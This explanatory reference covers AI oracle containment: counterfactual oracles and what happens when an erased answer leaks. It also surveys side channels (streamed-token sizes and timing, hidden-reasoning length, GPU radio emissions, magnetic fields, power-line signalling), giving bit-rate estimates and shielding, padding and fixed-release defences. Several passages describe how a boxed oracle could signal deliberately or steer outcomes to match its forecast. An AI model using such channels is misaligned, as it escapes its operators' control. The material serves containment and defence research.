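1. The oracle gives its answer, o, to a question about some measurable quantity, F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer from people. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an erasure, E, and give it a small probability.
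3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut down the oracle with a reward of zero, and then read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the value of F is known, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

The reward is

R = I_E S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. (This I_E is a switch and has nothing to do with mutual information.) S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected score to an honest forecast. One such rule is −(F − o)². Suppose that F is 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, and that the chance of rain is 30 per cent. An answer of 0.3 has an expected score of −0.21, and an answer of 0.5 has −0.25 (own example). No other answer does better than 0.3.

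The oracle can earn something only in the cases where nobody sees its answer, so it has no reason to write an answer that would influence a reader. Formally, the expected value of F given an erasure is the same whatever the answer:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E)

The oracle does best by reporting this value, which forecasts what would happen if the forecast stayed secret. People can read the forecast whenever there is no erasure.

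Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a toy version with 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The oracle, a small neural network, learned only from cases in which its forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the published ones, because it kept predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw a forecast. The answers are safe in this respect but less accurate about what happens when people read them.

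The design also requires that an automatic system be able to measure the result. If the operators ask whether a medical treatment works, they must therefore be committed to testing it after an erasure. They must not put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle could predict this and its forecast would then take account of people reading the second answer.

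### If an unread answer leaks

Armstrong and O'Rourke take a perfect box as given. What follows is this reference's own inference about an imperfect one.

If anyone outside receives the erased answer, or any other signal from the oracle, before the automatic system has measured F, then F may depend on what the oracle sent. E(F | E, o) no longer equals E(F | E), and the oracle can earn a higher score by changing the outcome to match its forecast. Suppose one of the toy companies would make a profit of 10 without a leak, but investors always learn the erased forecast. A forecast of 10 then leads to a profit of 13, an error of 3, while a forecast of 17.5 leads to a profit of 7 + 10.5 = 17.5 and earns a perfect score. If the forecast leaks only one time in ten, the best answer is about 10.13 (own calculation), close to the honest forecast of 10.

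Even rare leaks can do harm. An answer might gain the oracle G points of reward if the right person received it and lose it D points if nobody did. If the probability of a leak is q, the oracle gains on average when qG is greater than (1 − q)D. When q is 1 per cent, G has to be more than 99 times D, and a strict scoring rule might prevent that by penalising inaccurate answers heavily. But the oracle could give an honest, accurate forecast while sending a signal through the machine's radiation or power use. D would then be zero, and any chance of a useful response outside would make the signal worth sending. The recipient might, for example, tamper with the source from which the automatic system takes the value of F.

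The boxed agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* relies on a similar condition. That agent cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends when its human operator leaves the sealed room. It can't affect the outside world until then, and by then it has received all the reward it will get. A leak during the episode would break this argument too, but it would help the agent only if its effects came back into the room before the operator left. The counterfactual oracle's episode lasts until F is known, so if the oracle is predicting a share price three months ahead, an outside party would have three months to act.

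Operators could reduce the danger by asking about things that are settled within minutes and by switching off the oracle as soon as the automatic system has recorded its answer. They would still have to contain the signals it gave off while computing. They could also restrict a counterfactual oracle to a short list of answers. Without such a list, nothing limits what its published answers can carry if a leak has given it a reason to use them.

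## What the timing and length of answers reveal

The number of possible answers does not limit how much information an oracle can convey by choosing when to answer. Suppose an oracle may say only "yes" or "no" but can answer at any time within 1,000 seconds, and someone outside can tell which second it chose. It then has 2 × 1,000 options, so each answer can carry log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. Almost 10 of those bits come from the timing. If they can measure the time to the nearest millisecond, the timing alone can carry about 20 bits (own calculation).

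Timing also leaks information to people who can't read the answer. Someone who sees an encrypted message leave the building learns how long the oracle took, and even an honest oracle takes longer on some questions than others. Researchers have measured unintentional leaks of this kind in commercial chatbots, where the eavesdropper needed only a position on the network between the chatbot and its user.

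### Why encryption leaves the pattern visible

Language models produce text one token at a time. Most chatbots stream their replies, which means that they send each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, encrypts the words but barely changes the size of each message. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

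size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a constant. Encryption doesn't hide the gaps between messages either, because each one still leaves when the model has produced it.

Suppose C is 100 bytes and a chatbot streams "The rash is contagious" one word at a time, with a space before every word but the first. The encrypted messages are 103, 105, 103 and 111 bytes long. If the reply is "The rash is not contagious", a 104-byte message appears before the last one (own example). An eavesdropper who knows these are the only two likely replies can tell which one the chatbot sent.

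Usually far more sentences fit the pattern. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that "She has a ___ and a ___" can be completed with a four-letter noun and a five-letter one in nearly 800,000 ways. The team, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, therefore trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into likely sentences. It learned from GPT-4's replies, which have a recognizable style and often open with stock phrases. A second model guessed each later sentence using the earlier guesses.

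On 10,000 replies from GPT-4, the method reconstructed 27 per cent of the opening passages almost exactly and captured the topic of 53 per cent. The share of topics captured fell to 38 per cent for whole replies and 28 per cent for subjects unlike those in the training data. The standard for capturing a topic was generous, since the guess "sleep patterns" counted as a success when a reply said that alcohol can harm "liver function".

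Weiss and colleagues notified the affected companies in February 2024. Most fixed the problem within a month. Cloudflare, for example, began adding text of random length to each token. Four companies, including Anthropic, did not respond.

### Picking out one topic

*Whisper Leak*, by two researchers at Microsoft, showed in November 2025 that the problem still existed. The eavesdropper could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. The eavesdropper records only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them, and tries to infer from these whether a conversation is about a particular topic.

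The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the topic. They put 100 versions of a question about it to each of 28 commercial models, 100 times per version, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier on the traffic and tested them on wordings left out of the training data. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 100 per cent if it ranks every conversation on the topic above all the others. They put the score for random guessing at 50 per cent.

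The best classifier scored 98 per cent or more for 13 of the models, and the lowest score was 71 per cent, for an Amazon model. Message sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100 per cent and timing alone at most 64 per cent.

These tests contained nearly as many conversations about money laundering as about everything else. In real traffic any one topic is rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The researchers therefore estimated how the classifier would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected no false alarms when the classifier caught a fifth of the money laundering conversations. For eight models, they projected none even when it caught half.

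McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections conservatively, which seems wise because one false alarm can change them greatly. For four models, the projected share of correct alarms drops from 100 per cent when the classifier has to catch a fifth of the conversations to 10.5 per cent when it has to catch half. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions would cause exactly this drop. If the true rate were one false alarm in 2,340, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that a test of that size produced none. At that rate, fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms in the projected mixture would be correct when the classifier caught a fifth of the conversations (own calculation).

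Someone watching an oracle may not have to search through so much traffic. If the oracle answers ten questions a day from a known building, the observer knows which messages to record and may only want to tell a few likely questions apart. In that case, the scores from the evenly mixed tests are a better guide than the projection.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI, and later Microsoft, added a field of random text to each streamed message. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. Microsoft no longer considers the remaining leak a practical risk. Its view is plausible for mass surveillance, where a score near 93 per cent would still mean many false alarms, but less reassuring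 for an oracle with a handful of possible questions.

### What later studies found

Protecting messages on one network connection does not protect them on the next. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the major companies' own chat websites. In the other six, a classifier choosing among ten topics picked the right one between 73 and 98 per cent of the time. One reason is that an app built on a protected service may unpack the padded messages and stream the words to its own users one by one. An oracle's operators would have to protect every connection between the machine and the person reading the answer.

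*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) reports measurements from 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. The researchers' classifier identified the model with 97.7 per cent accuracy. The sizes of bursts of messages alone revealed an estimated 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one model out of ten.

The researchers also sorted users' questions into six kinds, such as programming, mathematics and summarizing. From the reply traffic alone, the classifier identified the kind correctly 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. That implies each reply leaked at least 0.9 bits on average about the kind of question, nearly as much as a yes-or-no answer can carry (own calculation). The models ran on the researchers' own server and the eavesdropper had a complete list of the possibilities,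 so the figures would probably be lower on real networks.

The same study recorded groups of AI agents working together on ten kinds of task. A classifier given no information about message sizes still recognized the task from the pattern of activity 54 to 59 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. Making every message the same size would therefore not have hidden what the agents were doing.

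### The length of hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the companies that run them keep this text hidden. When customers connect their own software to a model, the company often sends them the reasoning encrypted, and the software returns it with the next request. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), this saves the company from storing the reasoning. Customers can't read the encrypted block, but they can see how long it is.

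*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reports a test of whether the length of a model's encrypted reasoning block could reveal a secret. The model's instructions contained a secret number and an order not to disclose it. The test made the amount of hidden reasoning depend on one bit of the number at a time, while the visible reply stayed the same. In 80 trials, ten for each of eight bits, the block's length gave a usable signal of the bit's value. The response time gave a very similar signal, so a user who never received the block could have learned the bit by timing the reply.

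The author argues that better encryption cannot fix this leak, because it comes from how much the model reasons. Companies can stop reporting the number of reasoning tokens, but this helps only partly. *EchoCoT* (2026) reports that doing so cut the success of one attack on hidden reasoning to an average of 14.7 per cent across three models, but that it rose again when the attacker adapted.

An oracle limited to a one-bit answer could also leak information deliberately through the length of its reasoning. If it can reason for anywhere from 1 to 10,000 tokens, and an outside party can work out the exact number, the length can carry about 13 bits in addition to the answer (own calculation).

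### Padding, batching and dummy messages

Random padding makes message sizes harder to interpret, but an observer who sees the same reply many times can average out the randomness. Padding every message to the same size completely removes the information in message sizes. This adds traffic, which matters for a company with millions of users but hardly matters for an oracle. A thousand answers padded to 4,000 bytes each would total only 4 megabytes.

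Padding doesn't hide the timing of an answer. When Zhang and colleagues ignored word lengths, as if padding had hidden them, their classifier did little better than chance on GPT-4o but still identified the right topic 54 to 73 per cent of the time on DeepSeek's model. That model can produce several tokens in one step when it predicts them correctly, so the pattern of bursts depends on the text.

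In simulations, McDonald and Bar Or found that batching, or sending several tokens together, removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried when the groups held five tokens. But GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which already sent about 55 tokens at a time, still had a score of 83.5 per cent. Larger groups also make the text appear in jerks, which users dislike. An oracle has no need to stream its answers, so it could send each reply all at once, leaving only the total length and arrival time to observe. Microsoft recommends this option to users worried about privacy.

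Operators can also mix in dummy messages. In the *Whisper Leak* tests, these typically doubled or tripled the traffic. They cut the score based on sizes from 90 to 72 per cent for one of xAI's models, but only from 98.2 to 93.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini.

### Random delay and fixed release times

If every answer is a single message of fixed size, only its arrival time can vary. Operators could obscure this by delaying each answer by a random amount, but an oracle can choose its timing to allow for the delay.

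If the operators add a random delay of 0 to 9 whole seconds, the oracle with 1,000 possible release times can still send 6.6 bits. It can answer only at multiples of ten seconds, so that a receiver can round each arrival time down to the nearest ten without error, which leaves 100 distinguishable times. A random delay of 0 to 99 seconds still leaves 3.3 bits. Even a delay of 0 to 999 seconds leaves almost one bit, because the oracle can answer either immediately or at the last moment, and the two ranges of arrival times overlap in only one second (own calculation).

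If the operators release every answer exactly 999 seconds after they ask the question, the arrival time, Y, is the same whatever the oracle does, so its entropy H(Y) is zero. The mutual information between the oracle's behaviour and the arrival time can't exceed H(Y), so it is zero too. If the oracle is equally likely to finish in any of the 1,000 seconds, this schedule adds an average wait of 499.5 seconds, the same as the random delay of 0 to 999 seconds, which still leaks almost a bit (own calculation).

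McDonald and Bar Or likewise describe sending messages of uniform size at a fixed rate as strong protection, and random padding and delay as weaker protection with less overhead. They preferred dummy messages for chatbots because a fixed rate would slow the text that users see. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) calls such leaks "inevitable byproducts" of designs that put efficiency first, which an oracle does not have to do if its users can wait.

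The operators must fix the release time before the oracle starts work. If they send each answer at the next full hour after it is ready, the oracle can leak 4.6 bits by choosing among the 24 hours of a day (own calculation). If they set longer deadlines for harder questions, an observer could learn which questions they consider hard. If the oracle misses its deadline, the operators must send a message of the usual size that means "no answer" and count this as one of the permitted answers. They also need a separate clock to trigger the release, since a chip's power management can change how fast the oracle runs.

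The main drawback of releasing answers at a fixed time is that every question takes as long as the slowest one the operators allow. A machine that accepts one question a day and releases the answer the next noon can answer only 365 questions a year, even if it needs just a few minutes for most of them. Operators could instead submit a hundred questions together and release all the answers at once, but they still couldn't use one answer to choose the next question until the following day. A day's delay hardly matters to Yampolskiy's scientist choosing between two cancer cures, but advice during a cyberattack may arrive too late to be useful.

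## How much the hardware's radiation can carry

A radio receiver can reveal how long the oracle worked, even if the operators release every answer at a fixed time to hide this from anyone watching the network. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recorded the radio emissions of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics processor for home computers, while it ran a small language model. Their antenna was up to a metre away, and each token the model produced showed up as a separate burst. A listener this close to an unshielded oracle could count the tokens of its hidden reasoning even if the operators never released them (own inference).

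### Why a computer radiates

A conductor radiates well only if its length is a sizeable fraction of the wavelength, so how strongly a computer's changing currents radiate depends on their frequency. At 800 megahertz, the clock speed of some computer memory, the wavelength is 37 centimetres, so a cable or a few centimetres of circuit board is long enough. At 1 kilohertz, the wavelength is 300 kilometres and nothing in a computer radiates noticeably, although a magnetic field still surrounds the cables.

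Some of the strongest signals come from clocks, which keep the parts of a computer in step by switching at a regular rate. The computer's activity changes the strength of the clock's signal, much as an announcer's voice changes the strength of an AM radio signal. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this effect in graphics processors running neural networks, where the strength of the emissions followed the pattern of memory use.

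In open air, the power that reaches an antenna falls with the square of the distance, so each doubling of the distance weakens the signal by 6 decibels. Low-frequency magnetic fields fade much faster, by about 18 decibels per doubling for a small loop of current. The listener also has to pick the signal out of the noise from other transmitters, nearby electronics and the thermal motion of electrons in the receiver. A distant antenna receives the emissions of the whole machine at once, whereas a probe a few millimetres from a chip can single out the emissions of one part.

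### Emission security

Armies intercepted stray signals long before computers existed. Anderson's *Side Channels* describes field telephones in the First World War that used the earth as their return wire, so listening posts in the opposing trenches could pick up current leaking through the ground. By 1915, amplifiers let them hear Morse code from 300 yards away. After Bell's discovery about its cipher machine in the 1940s, the United States and Britain spent the 1950s trying to suppress emissions from their own cipher equipment. In the 1960s, NATO began work on standards for emission security, also known by the American codename TEMPEST, and its members eventually spent billions of dollars a year on shielding. The wider public learned of the problem in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed how to use a modified television to reconstruct the picture on a distant computer screen.

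After the Cold War, Anderson writes, people started to realise that "there had usually been nobody listening". Governments cut their costs by sorting equipment into zones according to the distance at which its signals become useless to an opponent, which is 1 metre for zone 0, 20 metres for zone 1, 120 metres for zone 2 and 1,200 metres for zone 3. Ordinary commercial equipment usually falls in zone 2, so an organization with enough land can keep its most sensitive machines far from the fence and shield only a few. In 2006 campaigners showed that they could eavesdrop on a Dutch voting machine from tens of metres away, and the Dutch government demanded a standard 12 decibels stricter than zone 1. By the inverse-square rule, 12 decibels is a factor of four in distance, so the safe distance falls from 20 metres to 5.

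The lack of people eavesdropping on hardware's radiation is less reassuring for an oracle than for an ordinary office. Edward Snowden's documents showed that the United States mainly used this kind of eavesdropping against diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York, and only against those of the handful of countries whose computers it could not compromise with malware. An oracle with valuable secrets and no network connection would be a similar target.

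### What a listener learns from ordinary operation

The most detailed recovery of a language model's words required a magnetic probe under the circuit board, directly beneath the processor. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* reports these tests on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a credit card, running a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. The researchers recorded the last step in producing each token, when the model scores all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. After training on many recordings of 50 medical and other sensitive words, their classifier was right 97.2 per cent of the time about which of the 50 the model had produced.

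They also tried to recover words that were not in the training data, by estimating the 2,048 numbers from which the model calculates its scores. For 25 such words, the right token was among the method's top 100 guesses 67 per cent of the time, but almost never among its top five. Narrowing 128,256 tokens to 100 gives about 10 of the 17 bits needed to identify the right one (own calculation). A listener might therefore learn that a conversation is about illness without learning which illness.

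The same 2,048 numbers also depend on the prompt, and the researchers used them to recover its keyword 88.7 per cent of the time. But every prompt asked the model to repeat "hello" and one other word, so this is weak evidence about longer questions. The researchers had also fixed the processor's clock speed and used an electrical trigger to mark the start of each computation. An eavesdropper would have to cope with a varying clock and find each start from the signal alone.

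Recovering a model's weights is harder. Horvath and colleagues put a probe over the exposed chip of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer, and extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. They needed roughly 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight, whereas *BarraCUDA*, earlier work on Jetson devices, had needed millions. They also had to choose the network's inputs. An attacker can't do this in the same way with a language model, because the model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers.

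Horvath and colleagues tried to recover weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from the radiation of an RTX 4090, recorded from a metre away through a pane of glass. They assumed they already knew seven weights and searched for the eighth. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top of 5,106 candidates. They describe this as evidence that the weights leak, but say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical. They estimate that without the seven known weights, finding a single weight could require trying up to 2⁴⁴ possibilities, or about 18 trillion. An attacker would have to repeat that search for each of the model's billion or so weights.

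A listener can recover a network's structure from much farther away. In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues studied neural networks through obstacles using the radio emissions of graphics processors. Xiao and colleagues later tested five high-end home graphics processors from up to 6 metres away and through walls, with a receiver that would fit in a backpack. They identified the number and types of a network's layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy, and settings such as the size of each layer with 94.0 per cent. They did not try to recover weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, notes that an attacker can count the layers of a simple network from repetitions in its signal, but that this is harder on chips that run many operations at once.

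None of these experiments used a data-centre rack, where the signals from dozens of processors would mix. On this evidence, someone in the next room could tell when an unshielded oracle is working and perhaps learn its design. A listener would probably have to get a probe inside the containment to recover the oracle's words.

### How fast a program could signal on purpose

Deliberate signals can be much faster. In *BitJabber*, Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos used a program with no special privileges to turn the memory clocks of ordinary Dell desktop computers into transmitters. It sent 300,000 bits per second to an antenna close to the machine, with fewer than 1 per cent of the bits wrong. It sent 100,000 bits per second to an antenna in the next office, behind 15 centimetres of concrete, with just under 0.5 per cent wrong. The signal was usable about 3 metres from a computer in a metal case,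 and more than 8 metres away if one side of the case was glass.

At 300,000 bits per second, a 100-billion-parameter model would take about a month to leak, compared with 25,000 years at one bit per second (own calculation). Zhan and colleagues chose to stop at that rate, using 100,000 symbols per second and three bits per symbol, but say that higher settings are possible in theory. Yu, Fu and colleagues object that most such experiments assume ideal radio conditions and a fixed layout. The *BitJabber* tests took place in an ordinary office with plenty of background noise, but the antenna stayed in one place. The computers also used an old type of memory, so the figures for current AI hardware could be higher or lower.

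An earlier method called GSMem, which also used the memory clock, performed much worse through the same wall. At 1,000 bits per second it got 38 per cent of them wrong, which Zhan and colleagues consider too many for real use. A leakage budget has to be stricter. If the errors are independent, each transmitted bit still conveys

1 − H(0.38) ≈ 0.042 bits

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no question. With ideal coding, that is 42 bits per second, or about 1.3 billion bits a year (own calculation). Operators can't assume that a garbled signal is harmless.

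Zhan and colleagues suggest several defences besides walls. Operators could run another program that uses the memory irregularly, which would disturb the sender's timing. Many clocks already shift their frequency slightly back and forth to reduce interference, but the pattern is simple and repeats, so a receiver can undo it. Manufacturers could make this much harder by using a secret random pattern. Operators could also monitor the radio spectrum near the clock's frequency, where the signal stands out clearly while the program is sending. But an oracle that can send slowly could spread a weak signal over a wide band, where a monitor would be less likely to notice it (own inference).

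### Keeping the signal below the noise

Operators can avoid having to anticipate each method by limiting the signal-to-noise ratio outside the wall. To hold a band of 1 gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second, the Shannon–Hartley formula requires

10⁹ × log₂(1 + S/N) ≤ 1,000

S/N ≤ 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷

The signal must therefore be about 62 decibels below the noise, the same figure MIRI gives in its proposal for monitoring data centres. Limiting the leak to one bit per second would require a signal 92 decibels below the noise (own calculation).

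A signal this faint can still carry information because a receiver can average many samples. Averaging n independent samples improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of n. When the signal is 62 decibels below the noise, averaging about 1.4 million samples brings the two level. A band of 1 gigahertz provides two billion independent samples per second, so the receiver can collect that many in less than a millisecond (own calculation).

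MIRI reports that some enclosures designed to meet NSA 94-106, a specification from the US National Security Agency, weaken signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 decibels. That figure compares the signal outside the wall with the signal inside, while the 62-decibel limit compares the signal with the noise at the listener's antenna. Such an enclosure therefore meets the limit only if the signal inside is at most 38 decibels, or about 6,300 times, stronger than the noise outside.

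Suppose that a program radiates 40 nanowatts spread evenly over a 1-gigahertz band, and that a listener catches everything that gets through the wall. Thermal noise in that band at room temperature is about 4 picowatts, so without a wall the signal is 10,000 times, or 40 decibels, stronger than the noise. Shielding and added noise would reduce the maximum rate as follows (own calculation):

| Protection | Signal relative to noise | Maximum rate in bits per second |
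|---|---|---|
| None | +40 dB | 13 billion |
| 60 dB wall | −20 dB | 14 million |
| 100 dB wall | −60 dB | 1,400 |
| 60 dB wall, noise outside raised by 40 dB | −60 dB | 1,400 |
| 100 dB wall, noise outside raised by 40 dB | −100 dB | 0.14 |

The decibels of shielding and of added noise add up only if the jammer is outside the wall. Let P be the power of the signal, a the fraction of it that passes through the wall, N the background noise and J the jammer's noise. With the jammer outside, the signal-to-noise ratio is

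aP / (N + J)

but with the jammer inside, the wall weakens its noise too, and the ratio is

aP / (N + aJ)

Inside the 60-decibel wall, the 40-decibel jammer would raise the noise outside by only 1 per cent, and 14 million bits per second could still get through (own calculation). MIRI puts its jammers inside the enclosure because they also have to stop neighbouring racks from signalling to one another. An oracle's operators would need to put their jammer outside, where it might interfere with other people's radios. The noise would have to be unpredictable and cover the whole band. Even then, a listener with several antennas could cancel part of it if the jammer and the oracle were in different directions (own inference), so shielding is more dependable.

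Distance works like extra shielding. Suppose an antenna half a metre from a computer running *BitJabber* receives a signal 30 decibels stronger than the noise over a 25-megahertz band. An enclosure that weakens the signal by 100 decibels would limit the antenna to 3.6 bits per second, or 114 million bits a year. At 100 metres the limit would be about 2,800 bits a year, and at a kilometre about 28 (own calculation). The kilometre limit is far below the 1,585 bits that a thousand three-way answers can carry. But a large dish might collect a thousand times as much of the signal, and an oracle might find a stronger transmitter than the memory clock, so operators would want a margin of several tens of decibels.

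### Where the shielding fails

Usually, little of the signal escapes through the metal itself. By MIRI's figures, a millimetre of mild steel would weaken an 800-megahertz signal by more than 1,200 decibels (own calculation). Real enclosures block far less because they have doors, seams and holes. The power that leaks through each opening adds to the total, so an enclosure with 100-decibel walls and a door seal that lets through a millionth of the signal provides only 60 decibels of protection (own calculation).

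AI hardware is harder to shield because it needs a lot of air, water and electricity, which all require openings in the shielding. A metal honeycomb can let in air and still block radio waves if its cells are deep and much narrower than half a wavelength, which is 1.5 centimetres at 10 gigahertz. But a wire through one of the cells would carry the signal across. Metal water pipes need a good electrical connection to the wall where they pass through, and power cables need filters. MIRI thinks that meeting the 100-decibel standard with so many openings would be complicated, so its own design relies partly on jamming instead.

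Enclosures can also get worse with use. Anderson describes a British embassy with the local secret police on the floors above and below, and warns that in such a place the police will pay the cleaners to loosen the gaskets that keep the shielding tight. Installers can also introduce faults, as Lockheed Martin did when it used the wrong types of cable and left out filters on ships it fitted out for the US Coast Guard. MIRI recommends that inspectors switch on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measure what gets out, a simple check that would catch many such faults.

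Low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through an enclosure that has no faults. According to measurements that MIRI cites, a centimetre of copper has little effect on magnetic fields below about 200 hertz but completely blocks those at 100 kilohertz. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) used the magnetic field around a graphics processor's power cable to send 133 bits per second to a $3 sensor, with an error rate below 1.2 per cent. They also sent text through 25 centimetres of concrete and out of a Faraday cage. The rate of 133 bits per second is about three times the fastest that MIRI lists for transmission through a cage, and it would amount to 4.2 billion bits in a year (own calculation). Although slow compared with radio, it far exceeds what a strict leakage budget would allow.

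Distance is the best protection against these magnetic fields, so a fence may help more than a thicker wall. Moving the nearest possible listener from half a metre to 50 metres away would weaken the magnetic signal by about 120 decibels, compared with 40 decibels for radio (own calculation).

A listener can also average recordings over months, though this does not get around the Shannon–Hartley limit. For a passive listener, averaging helps most with secrets that stay the same, such as the weights, because every run of the model gives another chance to record them. An answer that the oracle computes only once can't be averaged in this way. Shielding increases the number of recordings needed. Horvath and colleagues used two million recordings to look for one weight. Behind a 60-decibel wall, the same search would need two trillion, which would take more than 600 years at a hundred recordings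 per second (own calculation).

### Sound, heat and cooling water

Sound and heat carry data slowly unless someone has hidden a transmitter in the hardware. In experiments listed by Zhan and colleagues, programs sent 0.25 bits per second with the noise of a cooling fan, 3 with a hard disk and 230 with ultrasound from loudspeakers, though an oracle doesn't need loudspeakers. Heat carried 8 bits per hour between two computers side by side. That adds up to 70,000 bits in a year (own calculation), but the receiver would have to be almost touching the machine. Cooling water can carry data much faster if hardware is added. MIRI cites an experiment in which ultrasonic devices sent 4 million bits per second through layers of steel and water, and estimates that a device applying 10 millivolts to the water in a pipe could send hundreds of thousands. The air gap in MIRI's design blocks both signals.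 The temperature of the outgoing water would still rise and fall with the oracle's power use, though only slowly (own inference).

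## How much the energy draw can carry

Measuring the oracle's electricity supply reveals changes in its work sooner than measuring the temperature of its cooling water, because the current changes almost as soon as the work does. How much an outside party learns depends on where they measure. A probe on the circuit board can follow the current of one chip millions of times a second. A neighbour on the same power supply, or a program that reads a power meter built into the processor, gets a much coarser record. The electricity company may get one reading every 15 minutes.

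### From a chip's current to its secrets

A chip's circuits use most of their energy when bits change. Changing eight stored bits from 00000000 to 11111111 switches all eight, so it takes more current than changing them to 00000001, which switches only one. *PLATYPUS*, a 2021 study by Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, concludes that every such circuit leaks information about its data unless its designers took specific steps to prevent it.

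The cryptographer Paul Kocher (1998) announced that he and his colleagues had used power measurements to attack many smartcards, and that all of them were vulnerable. He did not believe any card then on sale was immune. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun gave a fuller account in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999). By then they had extracted keys from almost 50 products, and suitable measuring equipment cost less than $400.

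Some secrets showed up in a single recording of a smart card's current. If the card runs different instructions for a 1 in the key than for a 0, the shape of the current shows which one it processed. Programmers can prevent this by making the card follow the same steps for both. But the current still depends slightly on the data, and differential power analysis detects this by averaging many recordings.

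Kocher and colleagues illustrated the idea with DES, a widely used cipher of the time. Six bits of the key have only 64 possible values. For each value, an attacker can predict one bit inside the card during every recorded encryption, sort the recordings by that prediction, and compare the two groups' average current. The averages differ if the guess is right, but a wrong guess sorts the recordings almost at random, so the difference shrinks towards zero as recordings accumulate. In one example, the right guess gave a difference of about 40 microamperes, which was several times smaller than the ordinary variation in the current but clear after 10,000 recordings. An attacker can find the key six bits at a time, which takes far fewer guesses than trying whole keys.

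Kocher and colleagues warned that designers generally can't reduce the signal to zero, so someone with unlimited recordings could still find it. They advised designers to decide how fast a system could leak and still be secure, then reduce the leak to that rate, much as an oracle's operators would with a leakage budget. They also suggested changing keys often, so that partial knowledge of an old key becomes useless. Operators can change an oracle's keys often, but they can't replace its weights after every run.

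Anyone with a probe on the oracle's circuit board is already inside the containment. That would happen only if an insider helped or somebody tampered with the hardware before delivery.

### Neighbours on the same supply

In *C3APSULe*, Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer (2020) sent signals to a circuit board that shared only a power supply with the sender. The receiving board carried an FPGA, a chip that its user can rewire through software and that cloud companies rent out. The supply's voltage changes slightly when another component draws more current, and the researchers set up the FPGA to detect this. They did not have to touch or modify either board.

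An ordinary processor sent 6.1 bits per second by alternating between heavy work and rest, with 95 to 97 per cent of them correct in the best set-up. A graphics processor sent 2.0 bits per second, with 70 to 97 per cent correct depending on the computer and the receiving board. At 70 per cent, each bit sent carries about 0.12 bits of information, or about 20,000 bits a day with ideal coding (own calculation). Giechaskiel and colleagues estimate that a 256-bit key would take between 42 seconds and 45 minutes to leak, depending on the receiving board.

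These were small graphics processors for home computers. A data-centre chip draws much more power, which could strengthen the signal, but its supply may regulate the voltage better. The researchers recommend a separate supply for each board. A signal would then have to cross the building's wiring and two converters between alternating and direct current. The researchers give no figure for how much this would weaken the signal.

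Signals can travel through the building's wiring, though. Wolf, Larson and Thornton tested a rack of ten servers with no connection to an outside network (*Data Leakage in Isolated Virtualized Enterprise Computing Systems*, 2023). They measured the voltage at a nearby wall outlet on the same circuit breaker. When a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer running on one of the servers, went from idle to full load, a strong signal at 30 to 35 kilohertz faded. The virtual machine could send one bit per second by switching its load on and off.

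Conditions were close to ideal because the other servers were not doing much. *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, added simulated noise to their recordings. They could still tell the two states apart more than 95 per cent of the time when the noise was about six times as strong as the signal. Real noise from busy servers might be harder to filter out, because it would come from the same kind of equipment.

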